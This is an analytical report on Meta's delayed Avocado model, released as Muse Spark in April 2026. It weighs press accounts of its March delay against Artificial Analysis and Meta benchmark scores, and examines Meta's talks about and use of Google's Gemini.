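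None of this proves that post-training caused the delay. The first published version of that explanation appears to be Techzine's report on 13 March that post-training had "proved more complex than expected". Techzine credited its story to the Times, but the explanation isn't in the passages of Tan's article that Low, Gruber and Slashdot reproduced. Those passages do include the date post-training began and the target TBD Lab missed, and a writer could easily have inferred the explanation from these.

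It is a sensible inference, but not testimony from a Meta insider. Meta may have got roughly the results it expected, and then found them less acceptable after Anthropic and Google released new models in February. Several people told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had trouble developing an entirely new codebase for training, and that Meta eventually built Muse Spark partly with code and data from Llama 4. That trouble could also have delayed the lab by weeks, though the newspaper's profile doesn't link it to the March delay.

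Even if post-training was the problem, early March was a bad time to judge the result, because scores from one point in that process could be a poor guide to the finished model. *Life After Llama* describes how the developers penalised the model for using too many words in its reasoning. The model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to reason more briefly, and then improved further by reasoning at length again.

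### The targets Meta set for Avocado

Whether the March results were a failure for Meta depends partly on its goals. The most specific goals attributed to Meta are poorly documented. Second-hand accounts from late 2025 said the Financial Times had reported that Meta wanted to match Gemini 2.5 at launch and Gemini 3 by the summer.

The newspaper had sources close to Wang at the time. Storyboard18's *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang flags concerns over Mark Zuckerberg’s 'micromanagement'* (2025) summarised the newspaper's December report that Wang had privately complained that Zuckerberg's close control was slowing the work down. The newspaper's long profile of Wang in June 2026 doesn't mention the Gemini targets, but it quotes a former Meta AI employee who said that Wang, Zuckerberg and the TBD staff had "set a pretty low bar for Muse Spark internally and externally". This is broadly consistent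 with the reported targets, but the employee was speaking in hindsight and was plainly unimpressed, and the quoted remark doesn't specify the bar.

If the targets are right, Meta was more or less on course when the Times published its story, and its weak position came from the plan itself. Tan's sources placed Avocado above Gemini 2.5, the first target, and it had until summer to catch up with Gemini 3. Matching Gemini 2.5 in March 2026 would have put Meta a year behind Google, and matching Gemini 3 between June and August would have put it seven to nine months behind. Zuckerberg's talk of a "trajectory" fits such a plan well. The plan also took no account of what competitors would do in the meantime, and by mid-March all three had released stronger models than those they had in November.

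If Meta's goal was to match Gemini 2.5 and Avocado had beaten it, poor test results shouldn't have delayed the release, yet Tan's sources gave them as the reason. Executives may have raised their target after seeing the February releases, or the delay may have had another cause that the sources didn't know about. Matching Gemini 2.5 may also have been a minimum that Meta expected to exceed comfortably, so a model only slightly better would still have been disappointing.

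The target is also imprecise, because Google sold several models under the name Gemini 2.5. One of them, Flash, was cheaper and weaker than Pro and would have been much easier to match. Meta might have meant average performance over many tests, or only performance on the tasks that matter in its own apps. Other evidence points to higher ambitions, including Fu's suggestion that Avocado might outperform rivals and Zuckerberg's promise of a breakthrough, though both had reason to encourage their audiences.

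Meta described Muse Spark at its release as "small and fast by design", which is another hint that it never expected its first model to lead. Developers have to choose a model's size before pre-training, so if the description is accurate, Meta had accepted the limits of a small model during 2025, well before the disappointing tests. But the description is also convenient for a model that trails its competitors, and Muse Spark may have been the smallest of several versions in training. A modest launch target still seems plausible, even likely, but the specific Gemini targets need better support than second-hand accounts.

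### The schedule before March

Reporters' sources had disagreed about Avocado's release date since December. According to the CNBC story, many people at Meta had expected the model before the end of 2025, but "the plan now is" to release it in the first quarter of 2026, wording that Newsio copied. A day later, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave the date as "sometime next spring". The Wall Street Journal then reported that Wang and Cox had presented plans for Avocado and Mango at an internal question-and-answer session on 18 December. Yahoo Finance's *Meta bets on ‘Mango' and ‘Avocado' in AI race*, which summarized that report, gave the release date for both models as the first half of 2026.

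| Date of report or statement | Expected release | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | First quarter of 2026, after many at Meta had expected 2025 | CNBC's report |
| 10 December 2025 | Spring 2026 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| 18 December 2025 | First half of 2026 | The Journal's unnamed sources |
| 28 January 2026 | "Over the coming months" | Zuckerberg, in public |
| 12 March 2026 | At least May, moved from mid-March | The Times's unnamed sources |
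| 12 March 2026 | May or June | Reuters' unnamed source |
| 12 March 2026 | "Very soon" | Meta's spokesman, in public |

Only two of these were public statements by Meta, and neither included a month. Meta never publicly promised to release Avocado in the first quarter, in March or in May, so it could miss its internal target without breaking a public commitment, as it had with Behemoth.

The release dates reported in December can be reconciled. Spring begins on about 20 March, so a release in the last days of the month would have fit what sources told CNBC, Bloomberg and the Journal. TBD Lab's mid-March target was slightly earlier than Bloomberg's date. It looks like an ambitious goal that the lab set in January, after pre-training ended, within Meta's existing, looser plan.

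It is less clear whether the date had already slipped once by December. CNBC described what many employees expected, which may never have been an official plan, and Meta said nothing meaningful had changed, so both statements could be true. According to Tan, TBD Lab finished pre-training only at the end of 2025, so a release that year was impossible by the time CNBC published. Either those employees had been too optimistic, or Meta had once hoped to finish pre-training several months sooner. The trouble with the new codebase makes the second explanation believable, but nobody has published an earlier schedule that would settle the question.

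The size of the delay also depends on which plan is used as the baseline. A move from mid-March to May would have put Avocado at least six weeks behind TBD Lab's own target and outside the first quarter, but still within the spring window that Bloomberg reported and the first-half window that the Journal reported. Meta eventually released Muse Spark eight days after the first quarter ended.

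## What public tests showed

Outsiders could first run their own tests on 8 April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark. These tests can't reproduce the internal ones that Tan's sources described, which Meta ran on an unfinished model at least about four weeks earlier. But they score the finished model on the same scale as the two Gemini models those sources named, and they include separate results for reasoning and coding, two of the three reported weaknesses.

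### The release and the Avocado code name

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identified Muse Spark as the model code-named Avocado and reported that Wang's team had built it over the previous nine months. Bloomberg reported the same code name and development time, according to Quartz (2026). Both outlets had spoken to a Meta executive, so the identification is about as strong as it could be without Meta using the code name in its own announcement.

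Deccan Herald's *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* described Muse Spark as "part of a family of models known internally as Avocado". If that is right, Muse Spark, which Meta released in April, may not be the Avocado model that had disappointed the company in March.

Anyone in the United States could try Muse Spark in the Meta AI app from the first day. But running thousands of test questions requires an API, which Meta offered only to selected partners. Willison was still waiting for API access when writing *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (2026) and had to try the model by hand.

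Artificial Analysis was an exception because Meta gave it early access. The firm published its results on release day in *Muse Spark* (2026). Most of the outside scores from April therefore come from one firm, testing a model that Meta had supplied. The LMArena dispute raises the question of whether the public got the same model. There's no sign that it didn't, and a version tuned for Artificial Analysis' tests would presumably have scored higher on coding.

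### How the Intelligence Index works

The relevant version of the Intelligence Index is 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. It averages four equally weighted categories: agents (models carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools), coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the ten tests that make up these categories. Some have right answers, such as tests of graduate-level science or of programming, where the code must pass automatic checks. In another, GDPval-AA, models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams, and a separate AI model judges which of two attempts is better.

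Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, with the same prompts for every model. It estimates a 95 percent confidence interval of less than one point either way, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. That interval covers random variation between runs but not the choice of tests, which is a much larger source of disagreement about which model is better.

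Scores from different versions can't be compared. When version 4.0 replaced three tests that the leading models had nearly mastered, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, as VentureBeat reported. Llama 4 Maverick scored 49 on the version in use when it came out, but 18 on the version used for Muse Spark.

The index covers only English text. Artificial Analysis tests image understanding and other languages separately. None of the index's ten tests measures how well a model writes a story or an essay.

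### "Between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3" as a number

Two websites that republish scores from Artificial Analysis, Design for Online's *Google* and LLMBase's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 06-05*, give Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.6 points. LLMBase's page is for the version Google released in June 2025. For the original March version, Dataconomy's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Mar’ 25)* gives an estimate of about 30. Gemini 3 Pro had 48 points in January, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

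| Model | Release | Intelligence Index 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | March 2025 | About 30 (estimate) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | June 2025 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 51 |
| **Muse Spark** | **April 2026** | **52** |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 53 |
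| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 57 |

On this scale, the ranking from Tan's sources and Reuters' source would put the March model between 35 and 48 points, or between 30 and 48 if they meant the first Gemini 2.5 Pro. Muse Spark scored 52, four points above the top of that range. It was five points behind the two leaders and one point behind Opus 4.6, a gap small enough to be chance.

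Muse Spark's lead over Gemini 3 Pro, 52 to 48, is probably real but not very precise. Gemini 3 Pro's score dates from January and Muse Spark's from April. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade two of the tests and recalibrated one of them, so the two models may not have been graded in exactly the same way.

The reported ranking had put Meta roughly four to twelve months behind Google in March. But the finished Muse Spark scored about the same as GPT-5.2 from December and Opus 4.6 from February, so on this index Meta was only two to four months behind its rivals on release day. The best rival score was still five points higher.

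Artificial Analysis wrote that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier in a single release. That is a little generous, since Muse Spark still trailed by five points, but understandable after a 34-point jump from Maverick. Part of that jump came from a change in the type of model. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, pointed out that Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. It works through a problem before answering, which Maverick did not do.

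The improvement was also uneven, which a single score doesn't show. LLMBase lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on seven of the ten tests in the index, and Design for Online's *Muse Spark* lists Muse Spark's results on the same seven. All of these results come from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer support | 54.1 | 91.5 |
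| IFBench | Following instructions | 48.7 | 75.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Tasks on a computer's command line | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 21.1 | 39.9 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Muse Spark beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all seven tests, by margins ranging from less than four points to more than 37. The two models would have looked quite similar if tested only on science questions and long documents. Meta's internal tests were presumably a different mix, so a model that scored "between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3" on them could have scored above or below that range on the public index.

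The few available comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro are much closer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37 percent on Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and Muse Spark scored 39.9 percent. On CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics research problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1 percent and Muse Spark 11 percent, a difference of one or two problems.

### How Meta's scores compare with outside scores

Meta also published its own results and explained how it obtained them. *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that for most tests Meta used either a rival's published score or the score from its own run of the rival's model, whichever was better. For coding and agent tasks, Meta used the rivals' published scores where they existed. These rules are fairly generous to rivals, and a clear improvement on Meta's handling of Llama 4, when it advertised the rating of a model that people couldn't download.

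The scores are also close to independent measurements where those are available. Meta reported 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis measured 88.4. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images from many academic subjects, LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists 80.4 percent for Muse Spark, and Artificial Analysis measured 80.5. These results suggest that Meta reported the individual scores honestly, though it may still have chosen tests on which its model did well.

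The following table compares Muse Spark with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was Google's best model at the time. For the tests marked "Meta", the Muse Spark scores come from Meta. The Gemini scores come from Google or from Meta's tests.

| Test | Skill | Who tested Muse Spark | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Reasoning and knowledge | Artificial Analysis | 39.9 | 44.7 |
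| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge | Meta | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Reasoning | Meta | 42.5 | 77.1 |
| Coding Index | Coding | Artificial Analysis | 47 | 56 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Coding | Meta | 59.0 | 68.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Coding | Meta | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | Meta | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | Office documents | Artificial Analysis | 1427 | 1320 |
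| MMMU-Pro | Images | Artificial Analysis | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Charts | Meta | 86.4 | 80.2 |

### Reasoning

Muse Spark was close behind the leaders on reasoning tests that also require a lot of knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, it scored three points below Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both scored about 93 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was less than two points behind GPT-5.4, and on CritPt it had the fifth-best score Artificial Analysis had recorded.

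On ARC-AGI-2, however, Muse Spark scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. It got 42.5 percent, or 51 of the 120 puzzles that Meta used, while LLM Stats lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1 percent. Knowledge of science or history doesn't help with these puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid.

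If anything, the comparison favors Muse Spark. Meta used the public puzzles, which may have been in training data, and allowed two attempts at each, as the competition rules do. Rivals may have reported scores on puzzles that aren't public.

This pattern matches the internal memo from January, which praised Avocado's knowledge and said much less about its reasoning. The large ARC-AGI-2 gap makes it plausible that weak reasoning helped hold Avocado back in March.

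Gemini 3's standing on the same test is less clear. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 45.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, slightly more than Muse Spark, but only with tools and its slow "Deep Think" mode. The ordinary version would presumably have scored lower, perhaps lower than Muse Spark. The list is also a poor basis for fine comparisons, because it gives an implausible 40 percent to GPT-4.1, a much weaker OpenAI model from April 2025.

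Meta's best reasoning result came from Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel, refine their answers and combine them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported 58 percent on Humanity's Last Exam in this mode, far above the 39.9 percent that Artificial Analysis measured for the model working alone. The fair comparison is with similar modes from Google and OpenAI. Meta had only begun to roll out Contemplating mode on release day.

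### Coding

An executive told Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art, and Meta acknowledged that it trailed existing models in coding. In its launch post, Meta also said the model still fell short in coding and "long-horizon agentic systems", which handle tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks through a computer's command line, Muse Spark scored 59.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5 percent. Willison thought Muse Spark was "notably behind" on this test but competitive with all three leading rivals on a selection of others. Differences in test set-up could explain some of the gap, because Meta gave its model only a command line, and rivals may have used something more elaborate for their published scores.

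Artificial Analysis removes most of that doubt by testing every model in the same set-up on a related test, Terminal-Bench Hard. Muse Spark still trailed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model than Opus. On the firm's Coding Index, Muse Spark scored 47 points, compared with 51 for Sonnet 4.6, 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57 for GPT-5.4, according to *Life After Llama*.

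The published scores for Muse Spark and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fit a Coding Index that is two-thirds Terminal-Bench Hard and one-third SciCode. For Muse Spark, two-thirds of 45.5 plus one-third of 51.5 is 47.5, the figure Design for Online lists. If the coding category, which makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, uses the same weights, Muse Spark's ten-point coding deficit to GPT-5.4 accounts for 2.5 points, or half, of the five-point overall gap between them.

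On SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which test a model's ability to fix reported problems in existing programs, Muse Spark was only two or three points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The coding gap was therefore small on some tests and large on others, and Tan's sources didn't specify which kind of coding they meant.

Muse Spark did worse on longer technical projects. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives its score on AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, as 64.8, compared with 74 to 79 for its three main rivals. On MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, it scored 15.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, but Meta suspected that Opus had memorized some of the winning solutions. GPT-5.4, which Meta did not suspect of memorization, scored 18.6. Weak results are reassuring in a safety report, so Meta had less reason than usual to make its model look capable,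 although it says it tried to bring out the model's full ability.

One public ranking was more favorable to Meta. In Code Arena, run by the company behind LMArena, people ask two models to build a website or app and vote for the one they prefer. Arena's *Muse Spark debuts at #7 in the Code Arena* put Muse Spark above both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is an impressive result for a model with an admitted coding gap, but Code Arena tests a different skill. Voters see whether a page looks good and works when they click on it, but they can't easily see whether the model could maintain a large program for a week. Meta had also clearly prepared for this kind of request, since its launch post demonstrates small games and interactive web pages. Presentation can sway voters too, as it did when Maverick was on the text leaderboard.

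The public evidence supports what Tan's sources said about coding. The weakness persisted for at least four weeks after they described it, outside testers also found it, and the company mentioned it despite having strong reasons not to.

### Writing

There is little evidence on writing. Writing is the only one of the three reported weaknesses that Meta did not discuss at launch, and none of the standard tests in its published results measures prose quality.

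GDPval-AA comes closest to testing writing, because models must produce finished documents of the kind people produce at work. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark a rating of 1427, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4, 1648 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1320 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the usual formula for chess-style ratings, Muse Spark would win about one in five comparisons with GPT-5.4 and nearly two in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an AI model judges the comparisons, and it considers whole documents, including their calculations and layout, so a model that writes poorly could still score well.

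Human votes would be better evidence. Arena's main text leaderboard uses them to rank models on everyday chat, and on 20 November 2026 Anthropic and Google held all of the top ten places. That ranking came seven months after Muse Spark's release, so it can't show how the model compared with its rivals in April, and chat isn't quite the same as writing. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached sixth place on the leaderboard, so poor writing was not inevitable for Meta's models.

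The only other evidence is a minor finding in Meta's safety report that Muse Spark gave more varied answers than its rivals when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly. Variety is useful in a writing assistant, but the answers could still be dull.

The claim that Avocado was worse at writing than its rivals therefore rests almost entirely on the Times's sources. They could well be right, since they seem to have been right about coding, but nothing published in April does much to confirm or contradict them.

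### Where Muse Spark led

Muse Spark's most notable lead was in health. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations that OpenAI developed, Meta reported 42.8 percent for Muse Spark and 40.1 percent for GPT-5.4, the runner-up. Meta had apparently put a lot of effort into health, which many users ask about, and says that more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare training data for it.

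Muse Spark also led on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. GPT-5.4 was less than four points behind and Gemini 3.1 Pro about six. On DeepSearchQA, a test of finding answers by browsing the web, Muse Spark scored 74.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Meta chose the search engine that all the models used and warned that its set-up might not suit rivals' models, so the one-point lead doesn't mean much.

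All three leads come from Meta's own tests, but Artificial Analysis confirmed that Muse Spark was good with images, ranking it second on MMMU-Pro behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. These strengths hardly count in the Intelligence Index, which mostly tests text, so users who mainly asked about photographs would have found Muse Spark closer to the best models than its score of 52 suggests.

Muse Spark also produced fewer tokens to complete the index than some competitors, using 58 million compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Opus 4.6. Producing fewer tokens matters to a company with billions of users, most of whom pay nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about as many tokens as Muse Spark and scored five points higher.

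None of this contradicts the March reports, because Tan's sources had complained about reasoning, coding and writing and had not mentioned health, images or cost.

### What the April scores suggest about March

Muse Spark scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the index, although sources in the March reports had placed Avocado below Gemini 3. Both can be true if the model improved in between, and Meta's description of its training gives a rough idea of how much improvement is plausible.

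According to Meta, success on training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. By that rule, if Meta had trained steadily for ten weeks by mid-March, four more weeks would have added slightly less than half of what the model gained between week five and week ten.

If Avocado scored about 48 points in March, just below Gemini 3 Pro, it needed to gain four points by April. The rule then implies a score of about 40 in week five, which is believable. If it scored 35, just above Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed to gain 17 points, and the rule implies a score of roughly zero in week five, which is far too low to be believable for a model whose pre-training had gone so well.

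This calculation is rough. The index may not follow the same curve as Meta's training tasks, and better data or a corrected fault could have produced a sudden jump. But if the improvement was real and gradual, Avocado was probably much nearer to Gemini 3 than to Gemini 2.5 when the sources described it, and the gap that reportedly worried Meta would have been quite small. Meta must also have stopped training some days before the release to prepare for it, which left even less time for a large gain.

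Avocado may also have barely improved. Meta's internal tests may have put more weight on coding and unfamiliar puzzles than the public index does, and the finished model might still have ranked below Gemini 3 on them in April. Meta hasn't published a direct comparison of the two on its own tests. Its launch comparisons used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the right choice for customers but doesn't show how Avocado compared with Gemini 3.

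It is also unclear which model the sources had seen. Meta says it tested successive versions of Muse Spark at regular intervals during training, as well as several candidates for launch. Someone who saw results from February and talked to a reporter in March could have described a version that Meta had already replaced.

It is simpler to read the March and April accounts as describing one model at different stages than as describing two models. Axios and Bloomberg both treated Avocado as the code name for Muse Spark, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler reported that the bigger model had its own code name, Watermelon. The model that performed poorly could still have been a larger Avocado, which Meta might have held back while releasing a small one. Meta hasn't disclosed Muse Spark's size, but it described the model as small and had larger ones in development.

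### Why Meta released it before May

Faster progress than Meta had expected could by itself explain the early release. A gain of about four points would have put Avocado ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and executives might have considered that good enough.

But the coding gap remained, and the March reports had cited weak coding performance as one reason for the delay. Meta must have decided to release the model anyway. Executives may have lowered their standard, or they may never have required Avocado to catch up in everything. Their descriptions of the launch fit either explanation. One executive described Muse Spark to Bloomberg as "an early data point on our trajectory", and Wang called it "step one", with bigger models on the way.

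Meta also had a good reason not to wait. Axios noted that Anthropic had described its new Mythos model in the same week and that OpenAI was finishing another, code-named Spud. The ranking reproduced in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* shows that by 31 May at least seven different models had scores of 54 or more on version 4.0 of the index. Muse Spark's 52 points made it fourth in early April and would have made it eighth at best by then. Meta couldn't have known the exact scores in advance, but it knew that its rivals released new models every few weeks.

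Safety work may also have affected the date. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards fell into the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, so Meta had to build and check safeguards before release. If they were ready sooner than planned, Meta could have launched the model earlier. This is speculative, because Meta gave no dates for the work and none of the people who spoke to reporters in March mentioned safety.

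Meta's preparations suggest that the May date did not last long. Before the release, Meta gave early versions to a small share of its users, had the outside firm Apollo Research test a nearly finished version, and let Artificial Analysis run its full set of tests. Some of this could have happened in parallel, but all of it would be difficult to fit into a few days. Meta was probably preparing the launch by late March, within about two weeks of the Times report. The newspaper's sources may have passed on a cautious date that executives soon changed, or one that was already out of date.

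It is less likely that the reports of a delay were completely wrong, since Meta did miss the mid-March target and its spokesman had a chance to deny that the date had moved but didn't. The most plausible account is that Avocado improved modestly, that Meta decided to accept the remaining weakness in coding, and that another month of work would have lost Meta more ground in the rankings than it was likely to gain.

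## Meta's talks and purchases: using Google's Gemini

Meta's choice of AI models for its own work is evidence of how it rated the ones it had built. Whatever a company says about its model in public, it has little reason to pay a competitor for something it already has. This evidence is hard to interpret because companies also buy models for reasons other than quality, and much of what Meta bought before April 2026 was a substitute for Llama, not Avocado.

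### The talks about licensing Gemini

Tan's sources said in March that leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to power the company's AI products, but had not reached a decision. Rajan, Nair and Paul, in *Meta pushes AI model Avocado rollout to May or later, NYT reports*, repeated the claim, citing the Times, and gave no date for the talks. Oreskovic noted that it was unclear whether Meta's executives had talked only among themselves or also with Google. Negotiating with Google would suggest a fairly serious plan, but an internal discussion could have been one item in one meeting.

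The idea of using Gemini dates back to at least August 2025, when The Information reported that leaders of MSL had discussed using it to answer questions that people type into the Meta AI chatbot. They had also discussed using OpenAI's models in Meta AI and in the social media apps. The reporters had one source for the Gemini talks and another for the OpenAI talks. The Star's *Meta's AI leaders discuss using Google, OpenAI models in apps* (2025), a copy of a Reuters story, dates the report to 29 August. When Meta reorganised the division that month, sources told The New York Times that the company was exploring third-party models for its AI products, according to Tech.co's *Sources Say Meta Is Considering Downsizing Its AI Division*.

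Meta nearly confirmed the August story. A spokesperson said the company took an "all-of-the-above approach to building the best AI products", which included partnerships as well as its own models, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly looking at using competing AI models*. In March, however, its spokesman did not mention Gemini.

TBD Lab was about two months old in August 2025 and didn't finish pre-training Avocado until the end of the year, so the weak model that prompted those first talks must have been Llama 4. The March talks may have continued the earlier ones, and Tan's sources may even have been partly recalling those. That makes the licensing claim weaker evidence about Avocado than it seemed at the time.

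The talks are still some evidence of a problem with Avocado, because executives who expected to release a competitive model within days would have had no need to use Gemini. But a two-month delay could justify using Gemini temporarily however good the finished model was going to be, so the talks are better evidence that Avocado was late than that it was bad. Meta put Muse Spark into the Meta AI app on 8 April, which removed most of the reason for a deal.

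### Google's limit on Gemini

Meta was already buying Gemini for other purposes. On 28 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had told Meta around March that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. The shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to a Reuters summary in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Google Limits Meta’s Use of its Gemini AI Models, FT Reports*. Google had also restricted several other customers, but Meta was affected most because it wanted so much capacity. The summary doesn't name the delayed projects or suggest that Avocado was one of them.

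The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper, according to Bloomberg's version of the story in The Star, *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

Meta responded by telling staff to be more efficient with tokens, which suppliers charge for. The newspaper, quoted by Nusca, attributed this to both Google's restrictions and "a broader push to streamline AI costs", so Meta might have asked staff to economise even if Google had sold it everything it wanted. The restrictions were still in place at the end of June.

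According to Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*, Meta used Gemini for customer service, advertiser chatbots, coding, removing harmful content and detecting scams. The sources said Meta chose Gemini because it outperformed Llama. Thubron listed the same uses in *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI*, but the headline's claim that Meta "then got cut off" is too strong, because Google capped Meta's use without ending it.

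The cap is evidence about Google's supply of chips, not about Meta's models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in April that the company was "compute-constrained in the near term". Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that even Google's researchers had to wait for computing power. In June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power.

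In early April, The Information reported that an internal Meta dashboard had shown more than 60 trillion tokens of AI use across the company in 30 days, or about 1.4 billion a minute. Google said at around the same time that customers using its own models directly through its API were processing more than 16 billion a minute, as Thubron noted. Meta's total was equal to almost a tenth of that traffic, though it covered every model Meta's staff used, not only Gemini, and the two companies may count tokens differently. A customer of that size could plausibly want more capacity than Google had to spare.

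The date of Google's warning may also help explain why the licensing talks produced no deal. If Google couldn't meet Meta's existing demand in March, it would have struggled to supply a chatbot for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as well. Meta would then have had one more reason to release Muse Spark quickly. Neither newspaper reports that its sources made this connection, and the two sets of discussions may have involved different people.

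### Consumer products, coding and advertising

The claim that Meta uses Gemini can refer to powering a public chatbot, helping employees write code or improving advertising. Reporters have documented some of these uses much more thoroughly than others.

| Use | Outside model | Earliest date reported | Talks or actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users' questions in Meta AI | Gemini, OpenAI's models | August 2025 | Talks |
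| Choosing which ads people see | Gemini, Gemma | About September 2025 | Talks |
| Chatbots for advertisers | Gemini | Start unknown, probably before April 2026 | Use |
| Customer service, harmful content, scams | Gemini | Start unknown, probably before April 2026 | Use |
| Employees' coding | GPT-4 | Early 2024 | Use |
| Employees' coding | Claude | June 2025 | Use |
| Employees' coding | Gemini | Start unknown, reported June 2026 | Use |
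| Employees' office work | Gemini | September 2025 | Use |
| Building and testing a consumer agent | Claude | 2026 | Use |

Meta's use of rival models has the longest record in coding. *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta's Llama AI* (Hays, 2024) cites a current and a former employee who said that Metamate, an internal coding tool, had combined Llama with OpenAI's GPT-4 since at least early 2024. That year, Zuckerberg was publicly saying that Llama was competitive with the most advanced models. A June 2025 report described another assistant, Devmate, which ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. Employees said it did better than Meta's own tools on complex tasks, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta adopts rival AI models to boost internal coding tools* (2025).

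Meta's employees first got Gemini as office software. Gazetteer SF's *Meta's internal solution to its AI needs* reported that in September 2025 Meta announced staff would get Google's chat service with its built-in AI and NotebookLM, a research assistant. Meta said in an internal memo that it was building its own tools and using other companies' "where it makes sense". By December employees also had access to Gemini 3 Pro, according to GMX's *Meta lets employees use Gemini and ChatGPT*. So Meta's staff were using one of the two models that Tan's sources compared with Avocado three months later, and would have noticed if Avocado was worse.

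Less is known about the advertising talks. The Information reported that Meta employees had talked to Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to other companies, about using its models to improve Meta's ad business. The article described outside technology as an interim measure while Meta's new teams improved the company's own. According to Stocktwits' *Zuckerberg Needs Google's Help?*, employees had proposed running Gemini and Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, on Meta's advertising data to improve ad targeting. Stocktwits cited Meta's second-quarter results as the latest, which dates its article to between late July and late October 2025.

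It isn't known whether Meta went ahead with that proposal. The advertiser chatbots the Financial Times described are a separate use, since a chatbot can answer an advertiser's questions without influencing who sees the ad.

There is no good evidence that Meta AI ever used Gemini to answer the public's questions. The nearest documented case involves Anthropic's Claude, which Meta used to power and test an agent, internally named Hatch, meant to carry out tasks for consumers, according to The Next Web's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*, a summary of a New York Times report. One person told the Times that the public version would run on Meta's own latest model.

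### What buying a rival's model implies

Using a rival's model doesn't by itself show that a company's own is weak, since even a lab with the best model would want to compare it with others. Developers at Meta have used OpenAI's models to help assess the output of Meta's own models, and Bosworth said in July that Meta rents leading models as part of its development process, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Has Quietly Become One of Microsoft’s Largest AI Customers*.

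A shortage of computing capacity is another ordinary reason to use Gemini. Meta was short of chips, and a company that buys answers from Gemini is also renting the chips Gemini runs on. The Paypers' *Meta signs USD 10 billion cloud agreement with Google, source says* reported that Meta signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Google Cloud in 2025. The contract covers servers, storage and networking, so it is not evidence about the quality of Meta's models.

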